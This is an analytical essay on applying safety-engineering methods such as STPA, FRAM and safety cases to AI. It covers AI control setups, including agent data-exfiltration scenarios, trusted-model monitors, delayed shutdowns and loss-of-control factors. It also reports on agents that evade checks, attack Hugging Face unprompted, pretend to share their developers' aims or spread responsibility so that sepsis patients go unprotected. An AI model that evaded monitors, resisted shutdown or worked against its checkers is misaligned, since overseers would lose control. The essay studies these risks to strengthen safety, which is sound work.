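Reliable employees can make a system less safe if they reliably pursue a goal other than safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA gave its shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a milestone in building the International Space Station.

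Adding spare parts does not always make a system safer either. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend both redundancy and loose coupling, which means connecting parts so that problems spread slowly. The evidence from Dulac and colleagues favours loose coupling.

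### Whether the equation fits an emergent property

Hendrycks and Mazeika adopt much of this theory. They call safety an emergent property of a complex system, criticise the search for root causes, and object to requiring researchers to show a direct link between their work and a failure. Yet shortly before this, they break risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

The two ideas conflict if the equation is meant to explain how accidents happen. An analyst who studied the English plant one factor at a time would have found a dangerous chemical, some neighbours and perhaps a lack of protective clothing. The danger also came from the combination of a sensible instruction and an unlucky moment, which no single factor includes.

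A systemic hazard can also affect all three factors at once. At Boeing, commercial pressure contributed to a design that depended on one sensor, which raised the hazard, and to limited pilot training, which raised vulnerability. The aircraft kept flying after the first crash, which prolonged exposure. If such pressure makes each factor 20% worse, the risk rises by about 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. The equation gives the right total, but an engineer who used it alone might treat the three increases as separate problems and leave their shared cause unaddressed.

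The conflict disappears if the equation is used only to describe the result and to list the places where people can intervene. Emergent properties can still be measured. A traffic jam emerges from the interaction of many drivers, but a city can count the cars and the minutes lost. Similarly, an analyst can estimate how many people a chemical release would poison without knowing what would cause the release, and moving houses away from the plant protects the residents whatever the cause.

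The equation therefore works as a checklist, while system analysis explains how the accident happens. At the English plant, system analysis would show that the computer should put the reactor into a safe state after a fault instead of freezing the controls. The checklist would also prompt the engineers to consider a milder chemical, more distance and better protection. An analyst who used only Leveson's method might give these measures less attention, because it focuses more on preventing the dangerous state than on what happens afterwards.

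This reading fits an equation that Hendrycks and Mazeika call notional, but it makes systemic safety a different sort of pillar from the other three. Robustness, monitoring and alignment each lower one factor in the equation, while a better safety culture mostly works by getting people to do those three jobs properly.

Their defence of indirect contributions also needs a limit, because almost any research could claim to improve safety in some diffuse way. They propose checking whether the work improves safety relative to a model's general capabilities. System analysis could provide another check by requiring researchers to name the decision or feedback that their work would improve.

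### The four steps of STPA

STPA, the hazard analysis method based on Leveson's theory, does require analysts to name such things. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI in general. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) works through one case in detail, in which an imaginary AI company uses an agent to write code and run experiments. The agent can read secret code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy.

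The analyst first lists the losses. Mylius names six for the company, including lost productivity, damage to its reputation and legal violations, and concentrates on the theft of intellectual property. The analyst then lists hazards that could lead to each loss. Mylius lists 18 and selects one, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the agent must not send sensitive data to outsiders.

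In the second step, the analyst draws a map of the controllers that shows the commands they send and the feedback they receive. Mylius's controllers include the developer who gives the agent its tasks, a less capable but trusted model that rates how suspicious the agent's work looks, and a human auditor who inspects suspicious work. A "blue team" of staff maintains these protections and can shut down the whole deployment.

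The third step is to take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the shutdown command, they are:

| Problem with the command | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Missing | The blue team does not shut down the deployment when data is leaking |
| Given when not needed | The team shuts it down when no data has leaked |
| Badly timed | The team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak |
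| Wrong duration | The team keeps it shut down after investigating and fixing the problem |

The company would lose productivity but not secrets from the second and fourth actions, so the analyst has to record which hazards and losses belong to each action.

In the fourth step the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why somebody would take an unsafe action. Mylius attributes the delayed shutdown to competitive pressure. The blue team notices the attempted leak, but the company is in the middle of an urgent project, so the team lets the agent finish under closer observation. It makes this decision because business goals conflict with the security rules, the team wrongly believes that closer observation is enough, managers underestimate the damage a leak would do, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research leaders. The code leaks, and employees learn that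 business priorities can override a shutdown.

No equipment fails in this scenario. The alarm goes off, the team understands it, and the shutdown would have worked. An obvious remedy is to let security staff stop the agent without the research leaders' consent. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised letting the cyber tests continue after an alert, which similarly delayed the shutdown, though the reason may have been different.

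Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes. The best evidence that STPA is useful in practice comes from ordinary software. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers worked on an STPA part-time for five months and found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. STPA gives no probabilities, so a company that found two routes to the same loss would need another way to decide which to address first.

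### Loss of control without a malfunction

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) used the same theory to compile a table of ways in which people could lose control of a system that contains an AI, which analysts can use as prompts. Some entries concern models with goals of their own, but others require no malfunction. An operator may know that it should switch a system off but be unwilling to give up the revenue. A government may relax a rule because there have been no accidents, even though the rule, or luck, may have prevented them. Staff may rely on an understanding of the model's abilities that was accurate until the last update.

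These weaknesses can build up unnoticed until one event exposes several at once. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits, and a review whenever the system changes.

They studied only one simple arrangement, in which people oversee a system already in operation. They left out the managers and regulators above those people, as well as systems with several AI agents. They tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chats, and found it easy to apply. They did not compare it with other methods, and they leave open whether it would suit artificial general intelligence.

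*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three methods to a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. It uses the first, STECA, to check companies' published safety frameworks for gaps, as engineers check an early design. Four responsibilities had no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a deployment, although the documents did name someone who could expand one. Companies may have assigned these responsibilities internally, but outsiders can't confirm it.

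Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues found that staff could order an agent to stop too late, because the warning arrived late or the decision took too long. In their scenario, monitoring has a delay of 30 minutes, so an agent that makes one change a minute would have made 30 changes before anybody could react.

The third method, FRAM, is for finding out how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. It produced four patterns:

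- Controls loosen together. Exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and reviewers get more code to check in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but they all reduce safety.
- The company installs a new model overnight, while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
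- A reviewer reads the agent's explanation first, and then checks whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is right.

Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens. Engineers normally use FRAM to study how people actually work, but this analysis relied on public documents, which describe how people are supposed to work. Using FRAM also means assuming that nobody is deliberately evading the controls. Other analysts might have drawn the system differently, and Carlucci and colleagues did not have enough data to rank the hazards. The results are best treated as questions for a company to answer with its own records. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the time between an alert and a response, the age of each exception, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. Companies could publish summaries and show the sensitive details only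 to an auditor.

### When a team is less safe than one agent

Barrett and colleagues left out the case of several AI agents working together, which researchers can test directly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to single agents and to teams. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each coder.

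In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14, so a program that met it would miss at least half of the cases, and the agents had to choose between the two targets.

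With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases that teams caught was 59 percentage points lower than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its results on one task or from the model's general ability.

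Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Coders tended to keep to their own part of the work even when they saw harm they would have dealt with if working alone.

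The table shows results for all five models on the sepsis task. The last column gives the share of each improvement that these three behaviours account for statistically.

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 74% |
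| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 62% |

The percentages alone don't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap, because something else could have affected both the behaviours and the results. The safety lead is stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately changed the team. They had the manager make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. Agents then tested the program and fixed problems more often, and the program caught more cases. In Leveson's terms, the team gained a controller for the whole system, with feedback from the tests and the power to act on it.

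The manager wrote the safety document, which set requirements for the whole system, before dividing the work. The document did not lead to more testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it made coders more cautious within their own parts. Only the lead and the document together reliably restored teams to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. A lead alone gave uneven results with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

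Several more familiar remedies did not solve the problem. Having agents review one another's work was unreliable, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling each of the eight coders to take personal responsibility for the whole system didn't work either, perhaps because each could still leave it to the others.

The lead and the document together also worked best for the news recommender, although teams running Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. Diffusion of responsibility explains less of the gap there, since the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of it only with Opus 4.7. In a third set of tests, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted unethical help such as evading sanctions. Teams running Opus 4.1 wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent, and adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single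 agent's. Most other models started with smaller gaps.

All the models came from Anthropic, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. The comparison also treats the single agent's choice as the right one. That is reasonable for sepsis, because every missed case was fatal under the task description. It is less obvious for the news recommender, where a team that let through more misinformation also came closer to its target number of views.

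## Objections from safety engineers, and the replies

Leveson's view that safety depends on how the parts of a system interact also underlies several objections that safety engineers have raised against AI safety research. The engineers were criticizing an international report, AI companies' safety policies and developers' arguments for releasing a model, not the four pillars. Two of the objections still apply directly to the pillars because they concern work on the model itself. One is that a model can't be safe apart from a setting, and the other is that making a model more reliable doesn't necessarily make it safer. The objections about who sets the acceptable level of risk, how developers justify a release and which harms count apply to AI safety in general.

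### Whether a general-purpose model can be safe

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, was replying to the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. The central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, and the system includes users, operators and the procedures they follow.
2. A general-purpose model is one component, and it has no particular setting.
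3. Therefore nobody can call the model itself safe, and "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

The experts had defined a system as one or more models combined with parts such as a user interface or a content filter. Dobbe objects that this leaves out the people. An analyst using this definition can recommend a better filter, but not staff training or a ban on some uses. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, came to a similar view after a workshop on Leveson's methods. He advises building safe systems now instead of waiting for AI to be safe (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

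Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Because the definition refers to use, safety depends on the setting as well as the model. The safety of a diagnostic model, for example, depends partly on whether doctors can spot its biases and whether a shortage of staff leads the hospital to rely on it too heavily. For a system with one job, an analyst can name a hazard, such as misreading a "slow down" sign in fog, and estimate the risk. General-purpose models are harder to assess because developers often deliberately avoid stating what they are for. The companies that build products on these models know the setting but often can't examine the model or its training data, so the knowledge needed for a risk analysis is split between two organisations.

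A model used in many settings still has properties that matter in most of them. Suppose a model obeys instructions hidden in emails 5% of the time, and 1,000 companies have built it into products that read email. If the developer cuts the rate to 0.5%, the risk falls in all 1,000 products, though by different amounts. Few of the companies could have cut the rate themselves.

Engineers already assess components without knowing which machines they will end up in. The maker of a steel rod can state what load the rod bears and at what temperatures, and the buyer decides whether it suits the machine. An AI developer could similarly publish failure rates under stated conditions and list the uses it has not tested.

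A model is harder to rate than a rod, for which a few numbers cover nearly everything a buyer needs to know. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that prompts, connected tools and the way people work with a model strongly affect its behaviour. A rating from one product may therefore not hold in another. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was much easier to attack when it operated a computer through its screen than when it wrote code in a restricted environment.

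The rod example also suggests a stricter argument, that calling a model safe is meaningless without a safety standard. If nobody has said what would count as a failure, no test could show the claim to be false. But a rod bears the same load whether or not a standard exists, and people can recognise that a grizzly bear is dangerous without one. The standard changes how much the buyer can know. The argument still supports a weaker demand, that anyone who calls a model safe should be able to describe what unsafe behaviour would look like.

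"Oxymoron" is therefore too strong, since the same reasoning would mean that steel rods can't be safe. Dobbe's practical advice is easier to accept. When lives depend on a system, its designers may do better with a simpler model whose place in the system they can analyse. Work on robustness, monitoring and alignment, three of the pillars, can supply evidence about a component, but somebody still has to assess the system around it. The 2022 account of systemic safety allows for that assessment, but the narrower 2021 research proposals mostly do not.

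### Reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary

A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified. Dobbe, following Leveson, argues that AI researchers often mistake reliability for safety, and gives one example of a system that is reliable but unsafe and another of a system that is safe but unreliable.

Reliability is not sufficient for safety. Even if a facial recognition system never made a mistake, a government could use it to pick out members of a persecuted group. If the government were looking for 10,000 people, raising the recognition rate from 80% to 99% would identify another 1,900 of them.

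Reliability is not necessary for safety. Airlines can safely use weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong, because crews get live measurements during the flight and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Suppose the forecast is wrong for one flight in ten, and these safeguards catch all but one in a thousand of the errors. Then only one flight in 10,000 meets bad weather unprepared.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that treating safety as a matter of making systems work better also shifts responsibility onto front-line developers and consumers. Khlaaf and West (2025) make a related point about alignment in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. An aligned system pursues the goals people intend, but safety also covers harm that comes from those goals. The facial recognition system might be perfectly aligned with the government that bought it and still cause harm.

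This is a fair criticism of any claim that robustness or alignment alone makes AI safe. In the hospital triage example, teaching the model to read garbled notes did not protect any patients. A more robust recogniser is a greater hazard to the people the government is looking for.

The forecast example applies less widely than it seems to. An unreliable forecast is acceptable because the instruments and the pilots are reliable, so the system still needs reliable parts elsewhere. Weather also doesn't try to get past the instruments, and engineers design most safeguards on the assumption that the part being checked won't try to evade them. But a model that plans may look for gaps in the checking, as the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 tests did.

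A company can tolerate a model that often gets facts wrong if somebody checks the facts, but it is much harder to build a safe system around a model that works against the people checking it. Safety therefore comes close to requiring that a model reliably not undermine those checks, which is a good argument for keeping alignment as a separate pillar.

### Borrowed words and self-set thresholds

Khlaaf and West, who work at the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism". Their argument has this form:

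1. In safety engineering, a system is safe if its risk is below a level that society has agreed to tolerate.
2. No public process has set such a level for AI.
3. AI companies nevertheless use the language of safety engineering, and choose the levels themselves.
4. Therefore their claims suggest an assurance that they don't provide, and the companies end up deciding how many deaths are acceptable.

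In nuclear power, by contrast, Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. Starr was an engineer who had worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risks and let others decide which to accept.

Starr also saw that a total can hide a choice of values. One person disabled for a year loses as many days as 365 people disabled for one day each, so the risk equation gives both outcomes the same score. But somebody who cares most about the burden on each individual will think the first outcome is worse.

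Once society has set a tolerable level of risk, engineers can turn it into a requirement. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years and would kill somebody each time if nothing stopped it. If society tolerates one such death in 50,000 years, the emergency shutdown has to cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail at most once in 5,000 uses. On the scale of safety integrity levels (SILs) that Khlaaf and West reproduce, this requirement is SIL 3. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to the highest failure rate allowed at each level.

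| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Cut in risk | Tests without a failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | About 30,000 |

The company frameworks that Khlaaf and West criticise contain nothing as definite. One claim is that a model will not, by itself, try to undermine its developer's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, with no probability given and neither "undermine" nor "catastrophe" defined. Other terms, such as red-teaming, have changed meaning. In cybersecurity, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation notices and responds, while in AI it usually means trying to get harmful outputs from a model, with no particular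 use in mind. Aviation authorities, by comparison, certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general.

The change in vocabulary may also have political effects. Khlaaf and West cite a 2025 speech in which US Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They point out that power plants are reliable in large part because of safety engineering.

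*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes the same frameworks as security rather than safety. Security here means keeping a model inside a boundary its owner sets, whereas safety is a responsibility to society as a whole. The paper concedes that such measures can be useful, since keeping a model away from dangerous tools may lower the risk to the public.

A company could reply that it can't wait for agreement on tolerable levels, which Khlaaf and West themselves expect could take years or decades, because people are using the models now. Outsiders can at least criticise a threshold that a company has set and published. Numbers may also give a false sense of precision. Engineers can test a shutdown valve's single function 30,000 times under realistic conditions, but nobody knows which tests would show how often a model will undermine its safeguards, especially if the model can distinguish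 tests from real use.

This explains why the thresholds lack numbers, but it doesn't justify leaving the decisions to the companies. Legislators could decide which harms a developer has to rule out, who checks the evidence and who can stop a release before anyone has a trustworthy probability. Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation also does not specify how much risk short of an existential one people should tolerate.

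Khlaaf and West weaken their case by treating autonomous action by models as speculative. That view was easier to defend in 2025, before agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Their point about who sets the thresholds does not depend on that view, and the attack arguably makes the question more pressing.

### Safety cases that start at the finish

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries followed. Several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute have since taken it up.

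Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have mostly adopted just the name "safety case". These researchers justify using safety cases by pointing to the industries that already rely on them. In those industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases argue from tests of a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for example, focus on the decision to deploy a model for a limited period, and treat decisions about training as a possible extension. The record of safety cases in other industries is therefore little reason to trust the AI versions.

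Feakins and colleagues offer a comparison with aircraft. An engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not merely because test flights didn't crash. Engineers also test engines, for instance by checking what happens when a bird hits one, but the test is one step in a longer argument for the engine's safety.

Past decisions matter because the same test result can have different causes. Suppose two developers each report 10,000 safety tests without a failure. The first kept the tests out of training. The second had 50 failures at first and retrained the model on those same tests until it passed them all. The second model may have learned to behave well, or only to pass those tests. A safety argument must include the training records to distinguish the two models, because their final scores are identical.

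Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative whose top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two events that could make the claim false: the model helps somebody build weapons of mass destruction, or it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, the developer sets out, with evidence, what it did during development, at release and afterwards. Feakins and colleagues also reject Hilton and colleagues' suggestion that arguments from a company's culture matter mainly for less capable systems, arguing that the less anyone understands a powerful model, the more depends on the organisation running it.

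A longer document does not guarantee safety. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a similar complaint about safety cases for AI and argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), by specialists who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, adds that assurance can also address the wrong risks, use inadequate techniques, or fail to explain its claims to the public.

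The most serious reply is that the aircraft comparison assumes knowledge that AI developers lack. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by an AI safety researcher who used to work at an engineering firm, lists what such engineering requires. Engineers must know exactly what a device should do and in what conditions. They must also understand it well enough to predict its test results in numbers, so that a mismatch reveals something they overlooked. The writer's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe that worked the first time in the sun's outer atmosphere, where they could not test it beforehand.

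An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, might found a company and run it alone for years. Nobody could specify in advance what it should do each day, just as even Jeff Bezos could not have specified in 1994 how to run Amazon's cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist yet. The AGI would be valuable because it could do work that nobody had specified. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* similarly finds that generative AI disrupts nearly all the premises of traditional safety cases. Another problem is that a supplier can update a model without giving the company using it any say.

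Readers of the essay proposed several ways around this. One was to specify only the outcomes to avoid, as Leveson's methods do. If lightning would destroy a device, its designers can treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent, without describing everything else the device does. In reply to such proposals, the essay argues that nobody knows how to make an AGI dependably obey even "don't break the law". It would find loopholes in a detailed list of prohibitions, and nobody knows how to make it dependably obey a general instruction to respect their spirit either.

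Another reader suggested first making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks, such as resisting certain attacks. The writer compared this to a car that works 99.99% of the time on a dry indoor track, which is little evidence that it will work when driven fast in cold rain. A third suggestion was to build a dependable system from many AI agents, assuming that only a few would be misaligned at once. Organisations do this with people, but copies of one model are likely to share their faults.

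The essay calls engineering standards the bare minimum for something that has to work the first time, and says AI companies are nowhere near meeting them. So the reply explains why developers depend on tests, but gives no reason to be more confident in the results. If nobody can predict a model's behaviour from its design, test results are also weaker evidence of how it will behave in situations that weren't tested.

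Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods may not carry over to AI, and they praise the rigour of the existing tests. Their request is achievable, because a developer can record which data it removed, what it rewarded, which warnings it received and how it responded, even if it can't calculate how the model will behave as a result.

### Which harms to count

Safety engineers have traditionally considered physical harm to people, property and the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the University of York, argues that this is too narrow for AI. A chatbot can cause severe distress without injuring anybody, and psychologists have methods for assessing it. The paper therefore recommends that safety assessments include psychological harm even when it doesn't lead to an accident. Some of its authors are safety engineers, so this is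 partly a criticism of their own tradition.

In a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of the test prompts. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already defines harm as "physical or psychological". Dora, an automated assistant that talks to patients by telephone, could also cause harm indirectly. If it takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the hard ones and may burn out sooner, and exhausted clinicians make more mistakes.

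Existing methods need little change to cover harms such as distress. In a bow-tie analysis, engineers draw a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. If the event is abusive output from a chatbot, the causes might include poor monitoring, with more adversarial testing as a control. The consequences would include distress, with a limit on how long people can use the chatbot as a control. Some distress would be tolerable, just as some physical risk is.

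Fearnley and colleagues don't want to extend the analysis to systemic harms, such as discrimination or damage to democracy. These develop slowly and have many causes, so an analyst could hardly estimate how much a given model contributes. They also worry that "safety" would come to mean every good thing. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for dealing with discrimination and job losses.

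This limit matters less to the fourth pillar than the shared word "systemic" suggests. Systemic harm is damage to society, but a systemic hazard, such as the commercial pressure at Boeing, can lead to ordinary physical harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a wider definition of AI safety that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and economic harm. They argue that these harms share causes with catastrophic ones. For example, a language model can both produce hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because its training text contained both.

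Harding and Kirk-Giannini are also the only critics here who directly cite the four-pillar paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The paper defines its subject as research to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". They read this as an example of tying the field to catastrophes. The criticism is partly fair, but emphasizing these risks doesn't exclude others. The risk equation works for harms of any size, including an ordinary road accident caused by a misread stop sign.

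Both positions can be right because research and product approval have different requirements. Researchers can study a harm that nobody can measure yet, but someone deciding whether to approve a particular product needs to be able to estimate the harm and trace it to that product. Discrimination by a hiring model could meet this requirement, because an auditor can compare outcomes between groups, even if the effect of chatbots on democracy could not.

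### Whether AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject the idea that research belongs to AI safety only if it uses the methods of safety engineering. They accept that much AI safety research does use them, including work on robustness, anomaly detection and trojans, which covers a good part of two pillars. They would even count research on badly specified rewards as hazard identification. But requiring these methods would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. This would leave some harms unaddressed, especially those from AI agents, for which Harding and Kirk-Giannini see no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

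Their argument works against a strict rule, but few of the engineers propose one. Dobbe, Habli, and Feakins and colleagues want AI researchers to learn from safety engineering, and researchers can do that while also learning from philosophers. The example of licensing is also doubtful, because Leveson's definition of system safety already includes certification, licensing and political processes.

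"No analogue" is also an overstatement, because banks and armies have long protected themselves against their own staff. The new problem is a component that may work against its operators, that nobody fully understands, and that its owner can copy a thousand times.

Engineers who expect the methods of nuclear power to transfer unchanged to AI underestimate how different AI is, and some of them don't regard advanced AI as a serious risk. AI researchers who recognise the difference sometimes make the opposite mistake and dismiss decades of experience in running dangerous systems. Much of that experience concerns questions that don't depend on understanding a neural network, such as who has the authority to halt a deployment, what evidence they need, and what happens to staff who object to a launch.
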